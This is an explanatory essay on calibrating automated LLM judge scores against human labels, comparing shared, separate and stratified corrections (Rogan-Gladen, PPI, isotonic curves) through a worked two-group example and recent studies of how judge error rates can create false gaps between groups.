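# Calibrating automated judges across subgroups: separate, shared and constrained calibration

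## How judge scores are calibrated, and why groups can differ

An automated judge is a language model that scores the output of another AI system in place of a person. A developer with ten thousand chatbot answers to evaluate can pay people to read a few hundred, or give a judge a written rubric and have it grade them all. The judge may return a pass or fail, a score out of 100, or a preference between two answers. Some developers instead use a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate a text.

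Automated judges are cheap and fast but often wrong, so evaluators collect a small number of trusted human ratings, called human labels, and use them to turn the judge's scores into estimates on the human scale. Here, "calibration" means this correction. A calibration can be right on average and still wrong for a particular group of people, and a small group may have too few labels for anyone to notice.

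### Why the raw average is biased

The pass-or-fail case is the easiest to follow. A judge can fail a good output, and it can pass a bad one, where "good" means that a human rater would have passed it. Two numbers borrowed from medical testing describe how often this happens. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes. Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge will on average pass a share

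p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

of all outputs. The term on the left counts good outputs that got through, and the one on the right counts bad outputs that slipped past.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. When half of a system's outputs are good, this judge passes 60% of them. When 90% are good, it passes 84%. The raw pass rate is too high for systems whose true rate is below 75% and too low for those above it; at 75%, the two kinds of error cancel. Because the bias changes with the true rate, subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it. The bias also distorts comparisons, since the true rates of these two systems differ by 40 points but their raw pass rates differ by only 24.

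The errors can be large. The package page of the evaluation software *CJE* reports a test on HealthBench, a collection of health-related responses that physicians have graded. Two small models used as judges were overconfident relative to the physicians' majority verdict, gpt-4o-mini by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0.

Running the judge on more outputs does not help, because that only narrows the error bars around the wrong number. Statisticians measure this failure by coverage, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value; a 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, built ordinary 95% intervals from raw judge scores and repeated the exercise 50 times. The intervals contained the true value in none of the 50 runs. (The "true value" there came from ratings by GPT-5, a stronger model that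 stood in for human raters. Landesberg and Narayan call such trusted ratings "oracle labels", whether a person or a model supplies them.)

### Two basic corrections

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two datasets that both standard remedies use. One is a large set of outputs with only judge scores, and the other is a much smaller calibration set in which every output has both a judge score and a human label. Using only the calibration set gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while using only the large set gives a more precise estimate that is biased.

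The older remedy is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for the true pass rate:

estimated true pass rate = (p + Sp − 1) / J, where J = Se + Sp − 1

Here p is the share of outputs in the large pile that the judge passes, and the evaluator estimates Se and Sp from the calibration set. J is called Youden's J. For the judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, J is 0.60, and a judged rate of 60% becomes (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, which is correct.

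Dividing by J magnifies small errors in p, Se and Sp when J is close to zero. At zero, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its scores carry no information. Even a fairly decent judge requires many human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that with the error rates above, a judged rate of 30% and unlimited judge scores, it takes about 200 labels, split equally between good and bad outputs, to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

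Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, gets by without sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for any setting with many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. For an average it comes to

estimate = mean of S over the N unlabelled outputs + mean of (Y − S) over the n labelled outputs

where S is the judge score, Y is the human label, N is the size of the large pile and n the size of the calibration set. The difference Y − S is the residual. With the same judge and a system whose outputs are half good, 5% of all outputs are good ones that the judge failed (residual +1) and 15% are bad ones that it passed (residual −1). The mean residual is therefore −0.10, and 0.60 − 0.10 again gives 0.50. The method works equally well for marks out of a hundred.

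Its 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(variance of the residuals / n + variance of the scores / N). Since N is usually huge, the width depends almost entirely on the variance of the residuals and the number of labels, n. A more accurate judge has less scattered residuals, so it needs fewer labels to reach the same width.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), a later version of PPI, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, where 1 gives plain PPI and 0 ignores the judge and averages the human labels. The method picks λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge should not make the estimate worse than one based on the labels alone.

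The choice between Rogan-Gladen and PPI matters when groups are compared. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply, in effect, that PPI becomes biased when the calibration set and the outputs under test have different proportions of good and bad outputs, while Rogan-Gladen does not. In the running example, keeping the same judge but switching to a system that is right 90% of the time changes the mean residual from −0.10 to +0.06, even though the judge's error rates stay the same. Two groups can therefore need different PPI corrections just because the system is right more often for one of them. Rogan-Gladen avoids this problem only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and the outputs under test, and whether they are the same for different groups of people is an empirical question.

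Evaluators can also fit a curve that maps each judge score to the expected human label. With any calibration method, the residual is the human label minus the calibrated score. The average residual within a group is that group's remaining bias.

### Three meanings of "subgroup"

The word covers three different sets of people, and arguments about calibration sometimes slide from one to another.

A subgroup may be defined by who wrote the scored text. Suppose a university uses a judge to mark student essays, and some students write in their second language. If the judge fails essays for unidiomatic phrasing that human examiners would accept, its sensitivity is lower for those students.

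A group may instead consist of the system's users. For example, a health chatbot answers some people in English and others in Bengali. The chatbot writes everything the judge scores, so both groups have the same author, but they differ in who asked, what they asked about, and which language they used.

A group may also consist of human raters. Suppose a judge screens jokes for offensiveness, and older and younger raters disagree about the same joke. The judge gives the joke one score, so the residual depends on who supplied the label. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related problem, in which the people who rated the outputs in the laboratory differ from the population the system will serve after deployment. Part of the proposed remedy is to have the judge imitate raters with particular characteristics.

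It is at least coherent to assume one human standard when the groups are authors or users, and to ask whether the judge tracks it equally well for everyone. When the groups are raters, that assumption is itself disputed, and one possible answer is to use each group's own judgements as the standard for that group. Real data can mix the two cases. Only people who read Bengali can label the Bengali answers, so a difference in residuals between the English and Bengali answers might come from the judge or from the raters, and we cannot tell which from the residuals alone.

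Researchers also define groups more abstractly. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats known judge biases as calibration errors within groups that share one or more attributes, and tries to limit all these errors together. This requirement is called multicalibration, which means that scores must be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection at once.

### Why a wrong group estimate does harm

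Judges respond to features of a text that have little to do with its quality. Landesberg and Narayan point to length and style, since judges frequently reward longer and more elaborate answers regardless of merit. If a chatbot's answers tend to be shorter in one language than in others, a judge with this bias will score them lower at equal quality, and if they tend to be longer, it will score them higher.

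The opposite case is more dangerous for users. Imagine that only 60% of the chatbot's answers to Bengali speakers are good, and that the judge passes 95% of the good ones but also 45% of the bad ones. The judged pass rate is 75%. A company that requires 75% before launch would release the product even though 40% of its answers to Bengali speakers are bad. Scores that are too low also do harm. A student may get a lower mark than an examiner would have given, or a company may spend money repairing a service that was working.

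A large error in a small group barely changes the overall figure. If a group makes up a tenth of all outputs, a 15-point error in that group moves the total by 1.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from the sampling error of a few hundred labels.

### Where the question comes from

The choice between separate calibration and "constrained pooling" comes from a short paragraph in the limitations section of *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Landesberg published the paper in December 2025, and Narayan joined as an author in the January 2026 version. They warn that "calibration quality and ESS gains may differ across subgroups". ESS is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision as a weighted sample. They recommend diagnostics for each subgroup and, where feasible, subgroup-specific calibration or weights, or else constrained pooling.

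They do not define constrained pooling, which could mean anything between two simpler policies. In shared, or pooled, calibration, the evaluator fits one correction to the data from all groups and applies it to each group. In separate calibration, the evaluator fits a correction for each group using only that group's labels. Constrained pooling would then be any method in which the groups share data while some rule limits the errors within groups or the differences between them. This leaves much open, including what the rule should limit and how tightly.

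Landesberg and Narayan do not test the advice either. Their main experiment compares five versions of an AI system on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and a smaller one compares five versions on programming problems. Neither experiment compares groups of people, and the paper lists "subgroup-aware constraints" as future work. They do describe how an evaluator could check a group, by labeling a small sample from a given user segment and testing whether the mean residual there is zero. The package page of *CJE*, the software that grew out of the paper, explains how to pool labels across versions of a system and lists no feature for subgroups.

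### An example with two groups

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has produced 10,000 outputs, 90% for users in group A and 10% for users in group B. The true pass rate is 80% in both groups. The judge catches the same share of bad outputs in each group, but it fails a larger share of the good outputs in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% |
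| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Share the judge passes | 76% | 64% |
| Human labels | 450 | 50 |

The equation for p gives judged pass rates of 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76 in group A and 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.64 in group B. Anyone who looked only at the judge's verdicts would report that the chatbot serves group B worse by 12 percentage points, even though the true pass rate is 0.80 in both groups.

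The evaluator has the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 outputs and a budget of 500 human labels, but does not know the true pass rates or the judge's error rates. The outputs to be labeled are drawn at random, in proportion to group size. Of the 450 labels in group A, about 360 will fall on good outputs and 90 on bad ones. Of the 50 in group B, about 40 will fall on good outputs and 10 on bad ones.

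## The case for one calibration shared by all groups

The main argument for shared calibration is that human labels are scarce, and a single correction uses all of them. The evaluator in this example has 50 labels from group B, and only about 10 of them are for bad outputs. An estimate of the judge's specificity for group B would use only those 10, so one different verdict would change it by about ten percentage points. Pooling all 500 labels gives about 100 bad outputs from which to estimate a shared specificity.

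Extra judge scores don't make up for a shortage of labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that, for a Rogan-Gladen-type estimate, extra scores reduce uncertainty about the judged pass rate but not about the judge's error rates.

A developer can also fit a shared correction without knowing who belongs to which group. A chatbot company may not know which of its users are writing in a second language, and asking them raises other problems. If the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is actually good, the shared correction is right for every group, including groups that nobody has defined.

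### The invariance assumption

Lee and colleagues write that condition as

Pr_P(Ẑ | Z) = Pr_Q(Ẑ | Z)

where Z is the human verdict on an output, Ẑ is the judge's verdict, P is the set of outputs under test and Q is the calibration set. In words, a good output has the same chance of passing in both sets, and so does a bad one. The two sets may contain very different shares of good outputs. To apply the condition to groups, let P be one group's outputs and Q the pooled calibration set. If the equation holds for each group in turn, all groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, and a Rogan-Gladen estimator built from the pooled labels works for each of them.

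Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by common practice, since evaluators usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both sets. This support is limited, because a fixed judge and prompt ensure only that the same text gets the same verdict, apart from some randomness. Sensitivity is an average over all the good texts in a set, and those texts differ between groups. If one group's good answers contain more of the features that lead the judge to reject good answers, sensitivity will differ even though the judge is identical.

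They themselves list response length, style and prompt type among the things that may break the assumption. They also assume that the human verdict is settled, either because raters agree or because an agreed procedure resolves their disputes. This second assumption fails from the start when the groups are groups of raters.

Other shared corrections require stronger assumptions. A curve that maps judge scores to expected labels is right for a group only if outputs with a given score are as likely to be good in that group as in the pool. That likelihood depends on the group's true pass rate as well as on the judge's errors. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The first answer won about 51% of the test pairs, and they varied the share of such wins in the calibration set. Their fitted curve's estimate was 14 points too low when that share was 30% and 14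 points too high when it was 70%, while the bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.7 points throughout. When the shares in the two sets matched, however, the curve's typical error was 0.9 points, against 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen. A shared curve is therefore more precise for a pool, but it biases the estimate for any group with an unusual true pass rate towards the pool's average.

### Fitting the shared curve

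The method that Landesberg and Narayan propose is the most detailed version of shared calibration in this literature, so it is worth going through.

Isotonic regression takes the outputs that have both a judge score and a trusted label, and sorts them by judge score. It then finds the curve that fits the labels with the least squared error while never going down as the score rises. To do this, it merges neighboring scores wherever the higher score has the lower average label, gives both their combined average, and repeats until no reversals remain. If outputs with judge scores of 60, 70 and 80 have labels of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60, the top two merge and the fitted values become 0.50, 0.65 and 0.65.

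Merging leaves the total unchanged, so the fitted values have exactly the same average as the labels. Because the curve can never descend, a small, noisy set of labels cannot produce a jagged curve in which a better judge score predicts a worse answer. The curve is flat outside the range of scores in the calibration set because there is no data to fit there.

A curve of this kind gives long and short answers with equal judge scores the same calibrated score, although the long ones are probably worse if the judge rewards length. To account for length, the two-stage version fits a smooth model that predicts the label from the judge score and the answer's length, ranks all outputs by that prediction, and runs isotonic regression from rank to label. Because the isotonic step comes last, the average calibrated score still matches the average label, whatever model the evaluator used first. The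 evaluator can add other measured features in the same way.

The estimate for a system is the average of its calibrated scores plus the average residual on the labeled outputs, much as in PPI. Each residual comes from a curve fitted without the output in question, so no label tests a curve that it helped to shape. (A separate component stabilizes weights on old, logged outputs, which an evaluator who can generate fresh ones doesn't need.)

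The interval has to account for how much the curve would change with a different sample of labels. Landesberg and Narayan resample the prompts with replacement, refit the curve and recompute the estimate 2,000 times, then use the spread of the results to set the interval. With 1,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the total variance. Intervals that treated the curve as known contained the true value in only 15% to 52% of runs, depending on the setting.

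### How well it worked

In the main test, the five versions of the AI system, which Landesberg and Narayan call policies, answered the same English prompts from Chatbot Arena. One was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt, and another was the same model with a different random seed. The others were a larger Llama model, the 70B model with a modified prompt, and a version designed to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, stood in for human raters.

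| | Coverage of 95% intervals | Typical error (points out of 100) | Pairs of versions in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% | 8.3 | 90.9% |
| Shared curve, judge score only | about 95% | 2.2 | 91.8% |
| Shared curve with answer length | about 95% | 2.6 | 94.4% |

These are averages over many sample sizes and label budgets. The coverage and error columns leave out the deliberately bad version, for which the shared curve failed its audit. In a favorable setting, with 5,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at one-fourteenth the cost of having GPT-5 label everything.

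The curve mainly improves the level of the estimates, cutting the error there by nearly three quarters. On its own it does little for rankings. Adding length as a covariate improves the rankings but slightly increases the error in level.

This evidence shows that one calibration curve can serve several versions of an AI system answering the same English prompts, as rated by a single AI model. It is an extrapolation to conclude that groups of people can also share a calibration when users ask different things in different languages, or when human raters disagree.

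An accurate pooled average is also weak evidence that a calibration works. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used isotonic regression to calibrate judges against workers' ratings, and the bias of the average fell to 0.003 or less in every near-complete configuration. A constant fitted to the ratings, without any input from the judge, did about as well. An accurate average therefore provides almost no evidence that the corrected scores track differences between outputs, and none that they fit a subgroup.

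### The example under a shared calibration

Both groups in the example have a true pass rate of 80%, and the judge misses more of the good outputs in group B. To set sampling error aside, suppose the 500 pooled labels give the average error rates exactly. The pooled sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.885, the specificity is 0.80, and J is 0.685. Overall, the judge passes 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 64% = 74.8% of outputs.

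Shared Rogan-Gladen gives

- overall: (0.748 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.685 = 80.0%
- group A: (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.685 = 81.8%
- group B: (0.64 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.685 = 64.2%

The overall figure is exactly right, but both group figures are wrong. The false gap between the groups has grown from 12 points to 17.5. The correction has barely improved the figure for Group B, whose raw rate was 64%.

Shared PPI adds the pooled mean residual, 80.0 − 74.8 = 5.2 points, to every group's judged pass rate. A shared curve replaces each pass or fail with the chance that an output with that verdict is good, which is 94.7% for a pass and 36.5% for a fail in the pooled data.

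| | Overall | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Raw judge | 74.8% | 76.0% | 64.0% | 12.0 |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | 80.0% | 81.8% | 64.2% | 17.5 |
| Shared PPI | 80.0% | 81.2% | 69.2% | 12.0 |
| Shared curve | 80.0% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 7.0 |

All three corrections have the same form:

group estimate = 80% + m × (group's judged rate − 74.8%)

They differ only in the multiplier m, which is 1/J = 1.46 for Rogan-Gladen, 1 for PPI and 0.58 for the curve. (PPI++ with its best weight also uses 0.58 here, because for a pass-or-fail judge it is equivalent to the curve in large samples, as Chen and colleagues prove.) Rogan-Gladen stretches the gap because an imperfect judge compresses real differences by a factor of J, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. When the error rates really are the same, dividing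 by J is the only way to recover the true difference. In the example, the whole difference comes from the judge, so the right multiplier would be zero. We can't determine from the judge's scores which of these two cases applies. The curve does best in this example only because it shrinks every gap, including real ones.

Fiedler also derives the size of the error. Adapted to groups, with a subscript g for the group and "pool" for the shared values, it is

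bias = [θ_g × (Se_g − Se_pool) − (1 − θ_g) × (Sp_g − Sp_pool)] / J_pool

For group B this is 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.885) / 0.685, or −15.8 points. A weaker judge has a smaller J, so the same difference in sensitivity causes a larger error.

More labels drawn in the same way would not fix this. With the labels in the example, the usual large-sample formula gives group B a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 71%, which already excludes the true 80%. Ten times as many labels would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

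Something similar happens with real judges, though the recorded cases compare models or prompts, while the example compares people. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge the biology answers of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates from Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

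Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer agreed with a reference rater, a language model, on 92.4% of 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable responses across six ways of prompting. Those rates come from small samples, and a test did not rule out that they were equal. Stronger evidence comes from 300 cases run under both a neutral prompt and one that expressed certainty. The difference between the two prompts was 9.3 points when measured by the scorer and 2.3 points when measured by the reference rater.

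### Measured features in place of group labels

One can accept all this and still defend a shared calibration. When the groups are authors or users, the judge's errors come from features of the text, perhaps its length or regional dialect spellings, rather than from group membership itself. If the evaluator measures those features and includes them in the calibration, group labels may be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues suggest trying a version of this in future work by estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long responses, correcting each set, and combining the results. This requires only the milder assumption that, among outputs of the same quality and length, the judge's errors don't depend on the group.

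Suppose the judge passes 95% of good long answers and 70% of good short ones, whichever group they are for, and that 20% of group A's answers and 80% of group B's are short. This produces the sensitivities in the example, 0.90 and 0.75. If 80% of answers are good at either length, correcting short and long answers separately gives 80% for both groups and removes the false gap. The evaluator can fit this correction without knowing group membership, which is needed only to report each group's figure. Sharing the correction also provides more labels than calibrating group B alone. The calibration set contains about 104 good short answers, 72 of them from group A, while group B has only 40 good answers of any length.

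Suppose the lengths stay the same, but dialect spellings now cause the judge's errors, so that at any length it passes 90% of group A's good answers and 75% of group B's. Correcting by length now puts group B at 66.5%, hardly better than the 64.2% it had before. Length still correlates with group membership, but it doesn't cause the errors. Correcting by spelling would have worked, if the evaluator had thought to measure it.

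The approach therefore depends on knowing what the judge reacts to. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* reduced the documented biases it calibrates on across five benchmarks, but this leaves undocumented biases unchanged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts outputs by how confident the judge is, with separate error rates for each band, so it doesn't need to name causes. This should help a group whose extra errors come with low confidence, but not if the judge makes those errors with high confidence.

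Even well-chosen features can fail to account for differences between groups. A two-line answer might be complete in one language and curt in another, so the same length would need a different correction in each. Each added feature also divides the labels into smaller cells, and with enough features there are again too few labels in each cell. Features of the text can't account for differences between groups of raters, because the text is the same and only the raters differ.

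### What its defenders can reply

Shared calibration is meant for estimating overall figures and ranking systems. In the example, it gave the correct overall figure of 80%. If two versions of a chatbot serve the same users and the judge makes the same errors on both, a shared correction will also rank them correctly. On this view, the mistake was to use it to estimate figures for individual groups, which it was not designed to do.

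I think this reply is mostly right about overall estimates, provided the labels reflect the mix of groups in the outputs under test. Suppose group B grows from 10% to 40% of users while the chatbot stays exactly as good as before. The old correction now gives an overall pass rate of 74.7% with Rogan-Gladen and 76.4% with PPI, so the chatbot's quality would appear to have dropped by several points.

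Rankings are less reliable. Landesberg and Narayan themselves warn that rankings can reverse if the calibration error differs between the systems being ranked, as in Fiedler's biology case.

The other half of the reply is that the method includes an audit, in which the evaluator labels a small sample from each new setting and checks whether the average residual there is zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 labels for each version of a system, and separate checks for subgroups where fairness is a concern. But auditing a group requires knowing who is in it and collecting labels from it, and sharing was supposed to avoid both. Fiedler makes the same point about models. The evaluator needs labels for each model to find out whether a shared calibration is justified, so sharing can't save all the labels it seems to. The evaluator saves labels later, if the judge's error rates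 prove stable and can be reused.

In the example, group B's 50 labels are at the bottom of the recommended range. If the audit fails for a setting, Landesberg and Narayan advise recalibrating with labels from that setting or no longer reporting absolute figures for it.

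## The case for calibrating each group separately

Defenders of separate calibration would fit each group's correction on its own labels from the start, without waiting for an audit to fail. A shared correction removes only the pool's average error, so any difference between a group's error and that average stays in the group's estimate. If people have labeled a random sample of the group's outputs, a correction fitted on those labels also removes that difference, and nobody has to identify the cause of the judge's errors, such as dialect spellings.

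Separate estimates also work when the mix of users changes. When group B grew from 10% to 40% of users, quality appeared to drop under the shared corrections, although it had not. An evaluator with correct estimates for A and B can weight them by the new shares and still get 80%.

### How unequal errors distort a gap

Crayton sets out the algebra for comparing two prompts, and it works equally well for two groups of people. The judge's false-positive rate, α, is the share of bad outputs that it passes (1 − Sp), and its false-negative rate, β, is the share of good outputs that it fails (1 − Se). With these rates in the equation for the judged pass rate p, subtracting the true rate θ gives the group's signed bias:

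b = p − θ = α × (1 − θ) − β × θ

Bad outputs that the judge passes push b up, and good outputs that it fails push b down. (It is the mean residual of the raw scores with the sign reversed.) Writing this for groups A and B and subtracting one from the other gives

(p_B − p_A) − (θ_B − θ_A) = b_B − b_A

So the measured gap minus the true gap equals the difference in signed bias. In the running example, the judge passes 20% of the bad outputs in both groups, which adds 4 points to each group's figure. It fails 10% of the good outputs in group A and 25% in group B, which subtracts 8 points and 20 points. The signed biases are −4 and −16 points, and their difference is the false gap of 12 points.

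Two groups with the same error rates can still have different biases. If α and β are the same in both groups, the difference in bias is −(α + β) × (θ_B − θ_A), which is zero only if the true rates are also equal. Since α + β = 1 − J, the measured gap is J times the true one, so a true difference of 40 points between two systems was measured as 24 when J was 0.60. Equal error rates shrink a real gap, but they can't create one, or reverse one while J is positive, whereas unequal error rates can do both.

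A judge's errors can also cancel when two groups are compared. Fiedler had a judge assess two language models' answers to law questions, and it overstated the accuracy of each by 39 points. The measured difference between the models was 2.5 points, and the true difference was 2.6. Someone who checked only that difference would have missed the error in both scores.

The effect of a difference in error rates depends on the true pass rate. When 80% of outputs are good in both groups, a 15-point difference in sensitivity produces a false gap of 12 points, while the same difference in specificity produces a false gap of 3 points.

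### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification, meaning that a test's error rates differ between the groups a study compares. Crayton credits the general result to work that began with a 1954 paper by Bross. Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988) reviews the later work. In a study comparing past exposure to a risk factor in people with and without a disease, equal misclassification rates pull the odds ratio towards no effect, while different rates can bias it in either direction. Greenland's *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) adds that both kinds of misclassification tend to distort how much an association seems to vary between subgroups.

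Goldberg (1975) examined realistic error rates for medical screening in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*. False positives caused most of the bias in a difference between two proportions, especially through the difference in false-positive rates between the groups. The formula for signed bias explains why this would happen with a rare disease, since nearly everyone screened is healthy and could become a false positive. Chatbot evaluations often have the opposite balance. If most outputs are good, the judge's mistakes on good outputs matter more than its mistakes on bad ones.

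Walter and Irwig also show why judge scores alone can't determine each group's true rate or the judge's error rates. One imperfect test applied to two groups gives two numbers, the share of positives in each. But there are six unknowns, because each group has its own true rate, sensitivity and specificity. Assuming equal error rates across the groups removes two of the unknowns, while separate calibration uses human labels from each group to supply the missing information.

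In principle, three different judges could replace the human labels. Walter and Irwig show that three tests of the same people are enough to estimate every error rate without trusted labels, as long as the tests err independently given each person's true state. They doubt that this condition often holds, since clinicians with similar training are likely to misdiagnose the same patients. When that happens, the method underestimates the error rates. Language models trained on much the same text probably make the same mistakes too.

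### Two studies of models and prompts

Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen is the clearest recent demonstration with language-model judges, though its groups are models. Both models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

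These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge. The last five rows give Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Difference in J | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
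| Shared Rogan-Gladen | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Separate PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen even before calibration, although Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The judge understated Gemma's accuracy by 6.7 points and overstated Qwen's by 10.8, a difference in signed bias of 17.5 points. Shared Rogan-Gladen then magnified the false deficit by dividing it by the J from Qwen's answers. In mathematics, the shared correction nearly doubled the false deficit, even though the interval for the difference in J includes zero, so checking that interval would not have revealed a problem.

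Separate calibration did better, but not in every case. Rogan-Gladen with each model's own error rates no longer gave a confident wrong answer in biology, but its interval was more than 100 points wide. Gemma's J was close to zero, and the interval for its accuracy alone ran from 0% to 100%. Separate PPI++ worked well in mathematics and got the sign right in biology, using no more labels in total than shared Rogan-Gladen. It still overestimated Gemma's biology lead by about 10 points, and its interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so the error may be due to an unrepresentative calibration third. A second judge, calibrated on the same questions, gave a similar estimate of 13.7 points, which fits that explanation.

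Crayton's groups are different ways of prompting a model about things that don't exist. The automatic scorer had a pooled F1 of 0.916, even though its false-positive rate varied across prompts. F1 combines the share of the scorer's flags that were correct with the share of unsupported claims that it found. It doesn't count the acceptable responses that the scorer correctly left unflagged, so two prompts can have the same F1 and different signed biases. Across Crayton's prompts, the signed bias ranged from −4.2 to +14.6 points.

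The scorer overstated the difference between the neutral prompt and the one expressing certainty by 7 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Labels from a second reference model also gave a difference of 2.3 points between the two prompts, but no person checked either model's labels.

Crayton then tried separate calibration on a different pair of prompts, one neutral and one that insisted the invented thing existed. The difference between them was 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the first reference model. Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates for each prompt gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. Specificity is estimated only from acceptable responses, and of the 48 audited responses per prompt, only 25 and 28 were acceptable. One more mistake among those 28 would have changed that estimate by nearly 4 points.

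For comparisons like this, Crayton recommends labeling the same questions under both prompts and comparing the results directly. Evaluators can rarely do this with groups of users, because people in group B don't ask the same questions as people in group A.

The algebra in both studies also applies to groups of people, but the effects may differ in size. Two models can reason in very different styles, and Crayton's prompts were meant to pressure the model. Users of a single chatbot might differ much less, or much more if the judge performs poorly in one of their languages.

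Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, studied a case closer to groups of people. They first simulated a drug study with 10,000 patients, in which an automatic annotator reads medical notes and records side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Two more accurate annotators, each right on 94% of patients, gave worse estimates. One missed 25% of the side effects in treated patients and 1% in untreated patients, and gave 0.37. The other missed more side effects in untreated patients than in treated ones, and gave 1.43.

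They also rescored essays from a trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 young pupils. With human scores, the lessons had an effect size of 0.44. With scores from eight language models, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model that agreed best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. The groups here are pupils who had the lessons and pupils who didn't, and every model understated the difference between them. The models may have marked one group more harshly than the other, but errors common to both groups can also shrink the gap. Only human scores from both groups can separate the two explanations.

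### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, developed a general method that corrects each part of the data separately. It works as follows:

1. Divide the outputs in advance into strata that don't overlap, and record each stratum's share of the total, w_k.
2. Collect human labels for a random sample of n_k outputs from each stratum k.
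3. Within each stratum, compute a PPI++ estimate: the mean human label plus λ_k × (mean judge score on the unlabeled outputs − mean judge score on the labeled ones).
4. Multiply each stratum's estimate by w_k and add up the results.

Each stratum has its own λ_k. With many unlabeled outputs, the best λ_k is the covariance between labels and judge scores divided by the variance of the scores. This ratio is close to zero where the scores barely correlate with the labels.

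The evaluator can also choose how to divide the labels among strata. For the overall average, the best n_k is proportional to w_k × σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of (label − λ_k × score) in the stratum. More labels go to large strata and to those where the judge's errors vary most from one output to the next. If a judge is always wrong by the same amount, a few labels are enough to find out how much. The evaluator doesn't know σ_k before collecting labels, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's stated confidence. A poor estimate widens the final interval but doesn't invalidate it.

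When each stratum's share of the human labels matches its share of the population, stratifying provably never makes the estimate of the overall average less precise in large samples. In simulations with two strata, stratifying gave no benefit when the judge behaved the same way in both. When the judge's bias or noise differed between them, stratifying gave much narrower confidence intervals, while ordinary PPI++ was hardly better than using the human labels alone.

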